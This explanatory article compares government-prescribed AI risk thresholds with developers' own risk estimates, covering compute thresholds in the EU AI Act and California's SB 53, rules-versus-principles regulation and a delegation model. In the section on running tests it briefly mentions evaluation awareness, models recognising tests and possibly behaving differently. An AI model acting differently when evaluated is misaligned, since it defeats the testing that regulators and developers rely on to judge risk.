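# Government-Prescribed AI Evaluation Thresholds and Developers' Own Risk Estimates

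## Risk, thresholds and who sets them

Government-prescribed evaluation thresholds and developers' own risk estimates are two ways of deciding when an artificial intelligence (AI) model is dangerous enough to need special precautions. A legislature or agency can set a threshold, such as an amount of computation or a test score, that triggers duties when a model reaches it. Alternatively, the company that builds the model can write its own limits, test the model against them, and tell the regulator or the public how much risk it found, which is called its reported risk. Both approaches mostly apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main AI laws in Europe and California combine the two, but this is clear only when one examines each step between a dangerous ability and a legal duty.

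### Hazard, risk and safeguards

A hazard is a "potential source of harm", in the definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes from safety engineering. If a model might help a novice with a basic scientific education make a dangerous pathogen, that ability is a hazard, even if no one ever uses it. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adopts this sense of risk from an international guide for safety standards and contrasts it with the broader usage in business risk management, where risk means any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including gains.

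Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one kind of attack as a product:

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm a success causes. In an invented example, 20 people a year try to make a pathogen, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and a success kills 50,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. A model that triples each person's chance raises the expected toll to 30. The extra 20 deaths are the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. Developers choose different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI.

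Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting who may use it, lower risk without removing the model's underlying ability. Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of access with a multiplier on the harm: 1 for a model that anyone can reach through a public interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download, since users can then remove the safeguards. A multiplier of one tenth would reduce the 20 extra deaths to 2 without changing the hazard. Most of the inputs to this calculation are missing. For biology, Anterola and colleagues put no figures on N or h and judge the evidence too thin to support a numerical limit.

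### Three kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. The kinds of threshold in AI policy differ in the quantity measured.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For the pathogen model, the equivalent would be the largest increase a regulator will tolerate in the yearly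 chance of a novice causing mass deaths.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), at which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP. Training compute is used as a proxy for ability because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, but it doesn't measure what a model can do in biology.

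Exceeding any of these limits brings extra duties. A pass mark, by contrast, is the minimum score that a rule requires a system to reach on a named test.

Koessler and colleagues find that the closer a quantity lies to actual harm, the harder it is to measure. They would therefore use compute as a first filter, capability to trigger safeguards in practice, and risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set the capability thresholds. They argue for having a risk threshold because it fixes the acceptable level of risk in advance, so a company cannot talk itself into accepting whatever estimate comes out. Their main argument against relying on one is that estimates of AI risk rest on few past incidents and a great deal of expert judgement. A company that knows the limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the reliance on judgement gives it room to do so. They regard regulators as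 the most legitimate actors to set the level, but note that companies know what the models can do.

### From hazard to legal consequence

Getting from the pathogen model to a legal duty takes five decisions: someone names the hazard, chooses a measure, runs the test, sets the cut-off and acts on the result. A government or a developer can make each of these decisions.

| Step | What a government can fix | What a developer can decide |
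|---|---|---|
| Name the hazard | The harms that every developer must consider, such as mass deaths | Which abilities to track, and what kind of attacker to plan for |
| Choose a measure | Training computation, or a named test | Its own tests, public or confidential |
| Run the test | Who tests, when, and what they must disclose | The model version, the tools it gets, the effort spent on elicitation |
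| Set the cut-off | A number in the law | A level of ability in its own words, and when to revise it |
| Act on the result | Notification, minimum safeguards, penalties, a bar on release | Whether an unclear result counts as a crossing, and which safeguards are enough |

Whether a hazard is named determines whether any later step happens. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act name an outcome, which is a risk of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers then choose which abilities to watch, and their choices differ. Anthropic's policy used to list cyberattacks as a concern but had not yet set a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts,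 compared with 2 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber threshold triggered extra safeguards for the lower-scoring model, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for its model to cross.

The choice of measure determines how early anyone can know that a duty applies. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and evidence of actual harm comes only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it is hard to impose a duty on work done before the measurement. If the pathogen model's biology results trigger the duty, the duty comes too late to govern which biology papers went into the training data. Bommasani and colleagues also ask how far experts agree on the method of measurement, and whether outsiders can repeat the measurement.

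Two honest testers can get different results from the same model, depending on how they run the test. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and elicitation is the effort made during it to bring out the system's full ability. A tester who types in a few questions and gets refusals has measured a safeguard but learned little about the model's underlying ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and lists commitments on elicitation in seven of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for every evaluation report to state the model version, the test environment, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. Some recent models also show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise when they are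 being tested, and may behave differently because of it. A government can also do the testing itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview.

Standard risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk first, and Ziosi and colleagues place this step in the planning stage, before any analysis. Frontier developers follow that order only in part. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 does not name in advance the evaluations that would show a model has crossed its biological thresholds. It calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe, and the judgement comes later, in the report that accompanies each model. Developers can also change their thresholds. Google DeepMind updated its framework page (Google DeepMind, 2025) in April 2026 to add a new tier of "Tracked Capability Levels".

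Someone then has to act on the result, which is often inconclusive. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biology but treated the model as High as a precaution. In August 2026, after assessing its earlier models at High for cyber capabilities, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical, the next level up. Casper and colleagues report that several developers can no longer rule out "high" biological misuse risk, so unclear cases have become normal. Another developer could decide from similar evidence that its model falls below the threshold, and that decision stands unless a government has specified how to treat uncertainty.

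Rules differ in how much they prescribe and how much they leave companies to assess themselves. American law on lead in toys is close to fully prescribed, since Congress chose the hazard, the laboratory measurement and the limit of 100 parts per million. The EU's AI Act sets a fixed compute threshold, but providers of models above it conduct the evaluations. SB 53 leaves more to the company. The legislature defined what counts as a catastrophe, and each large developer defines the thresholds for deciding whether its model could contribute to one.

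### What a cut-off leaves out

Risk mostly varies continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, but a threshold divides it at a single point. US law applies heightened scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, although a bank with $249 billion is much the same kind of institution. On a biology test with a cut-off of 60 per cent, a model that scores 59 is about as useful to a novice as one that scores 61, but only the second triggers the duty.

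The larger problem is that people build thresholds around what they can measure. A developer can use a written biology test to help estimate P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the score doesn't reflect how many people want to try, what resources they have or how well society has prepared, all of which also affect the risk. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies tended to ask whether an ability could possibly cause large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that was, which can make a capability threshold too strict. The threshold can also be too lax if the test misses some way the model helps a novice.

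A threshold defined in words has a similar weakness. Anthropic's upper biological threshold concerns "significant help" to capable teams that seek weapons far more destructive than those of the past. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote that, at face value, this wording already fits Opus 4.7 and many other models. It added that such a literal reading does not match the risks its policy is meant to address, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anterola and colleagues take the episode as a sign that the wording is a poor proxy for the risk. The threshold may have been badly worded, or the company may have changed it when it became inconvenient, and an outsider with only the published documents has little means of telling which.

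Bommasani and colleagues still consider thresholds necessary, though imperfect. They advise lawmakers to choose a quantity that suits the law's purpose, and to keep the power both to adjust the threshold's value and to replace the quantity it is based on.

### From company policy to law

The practice began with companies. In 2023 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on its thresholds, evaluations and safeguards for severe risks. The first appeared that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). On 21 May 2024, at a summit in South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be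 "deemed intolerable". The companies could define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, or safeguards and the setting of use, and would take input from their home governments where appropriate. The UK Government also announced their pledge to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. At the same summit 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Four more companies joined the commitments later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Lawmakers and regulators then built on these frameworks. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define their own tiers of risk, which must be measurable and include at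 least one that the model has not reached. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a company in California can choose for itself how much help to a novice is too much, but is then legally bound by that choice.

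## Fixed rules or broad principles

A rule is a requirement specific enough that an inspector can check compliance without judging what is reasonable, such as the American limit on lead in toys. A principle states a goal and leaves the means to the firm. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. One of its examples of a rule is a requirement that developers fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. Rules and principles are the ends of a spectrum, and one law can be specific about some duties and vague about others.

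### Deciding early or late

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between rules and principles (which lawyers usually call "standards") as mainly one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or an official decides what a principle requires afterwards, when judging what a firm has already done. Rules are more expensive to write because lawmakers have to work out the right conduct in advance, though they only do this once. Principles are more expensive to use because each firm has to work out what the law will require of it, and the adjudicator then has to do the same for past conduct.

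Suppose, using invented figures, that experts need 2,000 working days to write a good rule on testing for biological hazards, and 100 days to agree on a principle. For each new model, the developer and the regulator together spend 10 days applying the rule, or 60 days applying the principle. The rule saves 50 days per model, so it makes up for the extra 1,900 days of drafting after 38 models. A rule on toy safety covers thousands of products, so it quickly makes up for the extra drafting time. If frontier developers release 20 models a year and the tests go out of date within a year, the rule on biological hazards never does.

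Kaplow also argues that firms are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires than to follow a principle whose content they learn only after acting. This is a serious drawback of principles for mass-casualty hazards. A court that finds a developer's safeguards unreasonable can award damages and warn other developers, but only after people have died. A principle aimed at such harms therefore needs an official to apply it before release, and that review adds to the cost of every model.

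Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is set from how complex the law is, two things people often confuse. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a very simple rule, which can cover a large model that poses little danger and miss a small one that poses a lot. A more complex rule, with separate limits for different kinds of model, might make fewer of both mistakes and would still be fixed in advance. So a lawmaker who finds a threshold too crude could write a more detailed rule before giving up on rules altogether.

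### Methods, results and plans

Lawmakers also have to choose what to prescribe. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe the two traditional approaches to regulating pollution. Performance-based regulation pushed firms to reach a desired level of emissions, while technology-based regulation pushed them to install specified control equipment. In AI, a pass mark for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) would be performance-based, and a duty to use a particular training method would be technology-based.

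Management-based regulation requires firms to make a plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2001) describes it as moving policy discretion from the regulator to the firm. The government directs firms to build public goals into their management and judges them by general guidelines that it provides. SB 53 largely fits this description, since its central requirement is that developers write and follow a safety framework.

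This approach has a mixed record in other industries. In a 2003 article with case studies from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, Coglianese and Lazer show that it can be effective, but also conclude that it entangles government and industry far more than other forms of regulation do. Regulators have to intervene at several stages of production, and it is unclear what "good management" means. Coglianese and Nash think the benefits of management-based strategies are too small or too unreliable for environmental protection to rely mainly on them. Environmental regulators can at least measure emissions to see whether a plan worked, but AI regulators worried about rare catastrophes have no such check, because a few years without a disaster are weak evidence that a developer's plan was good.

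### What happened when Britain tried principles

In the 2000s the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, moved towards principles such as a duty to treat customers fairly. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, uses the FSA to identify seven paradoxes, several of which concern the gap between the words of a law and how people apply them. Precise wording creates certainty only up to a point, because as rules multiply they become more complex, with more gaps and contradictions, and a firm can end up less sure of its position. Certainty depends on whether the regulator, the firms and the tribunals share an understanding of what the words mean. Black cites a comparison of the accounting provisions relevant to Enron, the American energy company, which found that the United States and Britain had almost identical principles and rules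 but applied them differently.

Those who enforce a broad principle can also rely on a number that the rules do not state. The rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market did not specify what proportion of a company's shares had to be available to the public, but the exchange used a rule of thumb of at least 10 per cent. Regular advisers on that market knew the figure, but an outsider who read only the rules would not have known it.

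Black argues that uncertainty can lead firms to make little use of the room that principles are meant to give them to find better ways of complying, though she notes that nobody had yet studied in detail how British firms put fair treatment of customers into practice. The FSA explained that duty in a stream of speeches and policy papers, and compliance staff searched each one for hints of a change. Consultants sold firms systems that shared core elements but differed in detail, and Black thinks it reasonable to suppose that this pushed firms towards common practices. Firms also have reason to be cautious because the regulator may later disagree with their judgements, which Black calls interpretive risk. If the regulator punishes every such mistake, firms demand detailed rules to protect themselves and the principles turn into a rulebook, but if it punishes none, the principles lose credibility.

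The strongest example in favor of principles in Black's account is a case in which the FSA punished conduct that broke no specific rule. Five Citigroup traders in London built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days. No rule writer had imagined them, so the FSA relied on two principles, on due care and on adequate risk management, to fine the bank £4 million and take back £9.96 million in profit. AI regulators are likely to face conduct that nobody foresaw, so being able to act without a specific rule would probably matter at least as much to them as to financial regulators.

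Black prefers a tiered approach, with detailed rules under the principles in some areas and principles to catch firms that exploit gaps in the rules. The FSA had something like this in practice, since its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. Principles also depend on regulators and firms already trusting each other, and on firms wanting to do more than the minimum. The financial crisis severely damaged the approach's reputation, but detailed rules "did not fare much better", as Black (2010) observes in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*.

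### A simple model of delegation

A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows when a regulator does better to leave a decision to a developer that knows more but has different interests. Suppose each AI model has a correct level of precaution on a scale from 0 to 100. The harm from getting it wrong grows with the square of the error, so missing by 20 points is four times as bad as missing by 10. The regulator's choices are right on average but scatter around the correct level with variance s². The developer knows its model better, so its estimates scatter less, with variance t². It also chooses a level b points too low, because it pays for the precautions and bears only part of the harm. The expected losses are:

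$$L_{\text{regulator}} = s^2 \qquad L_{\text{developer}} = E[(e-b)^2] = b^2 + t^2$$

The developer's random error, e, averages zero, so the term that multiplies e by b drops out. Letting the developer decide is better when b² + t² is smaller than s².

If s = 20 and t = 5, a developer with a bias of 10 points produces an expected loss of 125, against 400 for the regulator, so the regulator should delegate. With a bias of 25 points, the developer's expected loss is 650, so the regulator should decide. The two losses are equal at a bias of just over 19 points. The table shows some variations.

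| Situation | Developer decides | Regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 10 | 125 | 400 |
| Bias of 25 | 650 | 400 |
| Bias of 10, and the regulator learns enough to halve s | 125 | 100 |
| Bias of 25, and outside review halves the bias | 181 | 400 |
| Bias of 25, but the regulator's rule is two years old and the correct level has risen 10 points a year | 650 | 800 |

A regulator that gains expertise should take back decisions it delegated to developers. Review can make delegation worthwhile even when the developer is heavily biased at first. An outdated rule can lead to worse decisions than a biased developer who keeps up with events.

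The economist Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* began the formal study of delegation, in which a principal who lacks information lets a better-informed but biased agent choose from a set of permitted decisions. A law that fixes minimum safeguards and leaves the rest to the developer has that structure. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, points out that limits on the agent's choices stop an untrustworthy agent from following policies the principal dislikes, but have a drawback when the agent is trustworthy.

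Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, studies a slightly different choice, in which the principal either delegates the decision or asks the agent for information and then decides. A regulator who knew that a developer's figure was 25 points too low could add 25, but a developer who expects this correction can lower its figure further, which makes the figure less informative. Dessein finds that the principal should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty, which is close to the condition in the illustration. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A power to bar a model's release is a kind of veto, so how strongly this result counts against such a power depends on how extreme the conflict is between AI developers and the public.

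Nobody has measured b or s for frontier AI. Bank capital rules offer better evidence on the size of such a bias, since regulators can later compare a bank's estimates with its losses. The squared loss also favors developers, because it penalizes too much precaution as heavily as too little. A developer with a bias of 25 and a scatter of 5 would almost always take too little precaution, while an unbiased regulator would do so half the time.

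### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues examine nine safety practices, including evaluations, security and audits of training data, and recommend that governments start mostly with broad principles. The law would require developers, for example, to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how each company did so, with powers to demand information and correct bad practice. Before deployment, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would urgently build expertise, and the law would probably become more rule-based as good practice emerged. A few duties could be rules from the start, such as the categories of information that developers must report about their models.

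The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if some of them are wrong. Events since they wrote in 2024 bear on each assumption.

The case for broad principles assumes that frontier risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are immature. Both assumptions still look right for biology, where unclear test results are now normal. Reporting practices have matured a little, and a legislature could already base a rule on the Singapore Consensus's list of what evaluation reports should contain.

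Another assumption is that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. This is more true of training methods than of testing. METR, an outside organisation, introduced the safety framework, and Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can contribute a good deal to evaluation if developers give them access.

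The assumption about incentives is that competition pushes developers to spend less on safety than the public would want. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 to drop cyberattacks from its policy and to read its upper biological threshold narrowly are consistent with this. OpenAI, however, chose the cautious reading when GPT-5's biology results were unclear. These episodes don't reveal anyone's motives, but they suggest that b could vary a lot between companies and hazards. Schuett and colleagues admit that bad incentives support either approach, because a company that cannot be trusted with discretion needs rules but will also try to game them.

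They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, yet are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. The British tests of Mythos Preview show that a government body can acquire technical skill, though the institute is a research body without a regulator's powers, and its skill does little to help other countries review models. The assumption that regulators are better placed to judge than to write rules looks like the weakest of the seven. To decide whether Anthropic's narrow reading of its threshold was justified, an official would need the company's internal evidence and enough biology to weigh it. Writing a good threshold takes much of the same knowledge. It is probably still easier to assess one argument about one model than to anticipate every model, but an agency too weak to write the rules may also be too weak to reject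 a confidently argued safety case.

The last assumption is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. But twenty companies have now joined the Seoul commitments, and vague duties may be harder on the smaller ones. Limiting the duties to large developers, as SB 53 does with its framework requirement, deals with most of this problem.

On this evidence, the case for principles depends heavily on the oversight that is supposed to come with them. In the illustration, a developer with a bias of 25 does better than the regulator if review halves that bias, but worse without review. A government that adopted the principles and postponed the oversight would therefore do worse than if the regulator had set the rules itself.

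### Who decides what "appropriate" means

Critics of principles object that the legislature enacts a broad term and an official decides later what it means. Advisers on London's junior market had to make sure that companies had "appropriate" systems of corporate governance, and the meaning of "appropriate" developed among people who dealt with one another regularly. Black also describes how an earlier British regulator used broad suitability requirements to make firms review their past pension sales, although the mis-selling had gone on for years. Such cases contribute to the common complaint that regulators use principles to change the law retrospectively.

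An AI developer could face the same treatment if it released a model with safeguards that everyone considered appropriate at the time. The public has the opposite worry, that officials under commercial or political pressure will accept almost anything as appropriate. The EU's Code of Practice raises both concerns wherever it leaves signatories to define their own risk tiers. A legislature can set a bad threshold in a statute, but anyone can see when it changes the number.

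### When compliance stands in for safety

Defenders of principles reply that rules go out of date and that firms come to treat compliance as safety. Their best-known evidence is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Equipment faults started it, and operators made it much worse by shutting off emergency cooling. *The Need For Change* (1979), the presidential commission's report on the accident, often called the Kemeny report, found that the regulations were so voluminous and complex that complying with them took immense effort, and that "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety".

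The content of the rules made this worse. Regulators and industry had designed plants around the worst possible equipment failures, such as a break in a huge cooling pipe, which develops so fast that machines have to respond automatically. They had studied smaller faults much less, though these develop slowly and depend on people to respond. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and no system suppressed the unimportant ones. No instrument directly showed the operators that cooling water was turning to steam. Time's *Energy*, a news report on the findings, notes that the operators' training had met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standards, which the inquiry called "shallow".

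Before the accident at Three Mile Island, there were warnings outside the regulations. Thirteen months earlier, a senior engineer at the company that supplied the plant's steam system had reported that operators in a similar incident had mistakenly turned off emergency cooling. He urged clear new instructions, but none were issued. The President's Commission on the accident also found the regulator so preoccupied with licensing plants that it did not give overall safety primary consideration.

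An AI law could repeat this pattern if it required tests for one dramatic scenario and developers stopped looking for others. But the evidence comes from one accident at one plant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island did not examine the whole industry, and it had no similar plant regulated under broad principles for comparison. Much of the trouble came from rules about the wrong things, and better rules on operator training might have helped. According to Schuett and colleagues, American nuclear regulation later kept its concrete rules but made them more principle-based.

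A broad duty is also hard to enforce. The inquiry's remedy was "an absorbing concern with safety", which no inspector can check. Black reports that negotiation works well with firms that know what they should do and are inclined to do it. With firms that are neither informed nor willing, a supervisor does better with a clear rule to point to. The Citigroup fine shows that a regulator can enforce a principle without a more specific rule, but the FSA had extensive powers, the courts played little part, and the trades and their profits were on record. An AI regulator that wanted to stop a release would have to prove before any harm occurred that safeguards were inadequate, largely from evidence the developer holds. In the United States it might have to do so in court. A rule can make part of that task easier by requiring a safety case by a set date and specifying its contents. An inspector can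 then check whether the document arrived complete and on time, though someone still has to judge whether its argument is good enough.

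## Training compute as the legal trigger

An inspector can check whether a model crosses a compute threshold with arithmetic, using the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, without judging whether the model is dangerous. However, compute is only a rough guide to hazard, and it has become less reliable as training methods have changed.

### Counting the operations

A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Total training compute is therefore roughly:

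$$C = 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a similar design and used a similar amount of training compute.

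| Model | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Compute (C) | Share of the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | about 30 billion | about 15 trillion | about 2.7 × 10^24 | 27% |

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they actually achieve. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, performs about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of top speed, and 2.6 × 10^25 at 30 per cent. Both totals are well above the EU's threshold, so uncertainty about the share achieved matters only for training runs close to it.

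In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss comparing the two counts to check what developers declare. They also consider protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, which might reveal undeclared training runs. Outsiders can check little themselves. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only company among those that had recently released reasoning models to share detailed information about its training methods or compute.

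### Above and below the European line

The EU's compute threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then counts as one "with systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, such as evaluating it and reporting serious incidents.

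The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first. A company that has reserved enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows before training starts that its model will meet the condition. *Recital 112*, the lawmakers' explanation as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this advance allocation of computing resources as a reason for the early deadline. Erben and colleagues propose that notice should be due when a developer commits resources to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. They add that the law needs to be clearer about how certain the developer has to be that the condition will be met.

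When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The developer might show, for example, that an inefficient training run produced a model far less capable than the leading ones. The Commission must reject the argument if the developer fails to demonstrate it.

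For a model below the compute threshold, the legal trigger is designation by the European Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its *AI Scientific Panel*, a body of 60 independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data and the amount of compute. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

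The threshold therefore mostly determines who has to argue the case. Meta would have to persuade the Commission that Llama 3.1 405B did not belong in the category, while the Commission would have to justify adding DeepSeek-V3. An agency with few technical staff could easily fail to designate a capable model below the threshold, even though it has the power to do so.

The Commission's guidelines add two further thresholds. A model normally counts as general-purpose, and so falls under the Act's basic duties, if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the draft had set this threshold at 10^22. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than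 a third of the original's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that compute, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, which is about as much as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3.

### Whether the figure changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, and the consolidated text of Article 51 still has the 10^25 threshold. It is less certain whether the guidelines changed. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them 18 July 2025, while a legal update on Mondaq lists guidelines on the same subject dated 18 July 2026. The matching day and month suggest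 that one year is wrong, but there could be a second version. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes them as a guide to enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026 and can include fines.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when needed to reflect the state of the art. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of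 models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had made no commitment.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice was written for a much smaller group of providers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, its drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjustments to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which can require opposite changes. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A threshold meant to capture the same ability would fall from 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^24 in three years. A threshold meant to capture only the largest models would have to rise. Epoch AI, a research organisation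 that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, the threshold would rise to about 1.3 × 10^27 over the same period.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favors raising the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues also favor raising it, and recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen doesn't become safer when 20 better models appear. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, including in models that run on a personal computer. If the Commission raises the threshold to keep the list of models short, it will need another way to deal with abilities that have become widely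 available.

### California's higher line

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU threshold but well below California's. The total includes compute from the original training run and from the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The statute gives developers no procedure for rebutting the classification and officials no power to designate a smaller model.

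SB 53 also has a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only these companies have to write and publish a safety framework. Starting in 2027, state officials can recommend changes to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to enact them. California therefore offers more certainty than the EU, but has fewer ways to correct a threshold that turns out to be wrong.

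### Where compute and hazard separate

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding and search. Yet it very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier versions of GPT had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if that trend had continued. A legal threshold set between the training compute of GPT-5 and that of GPT-4.5 would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

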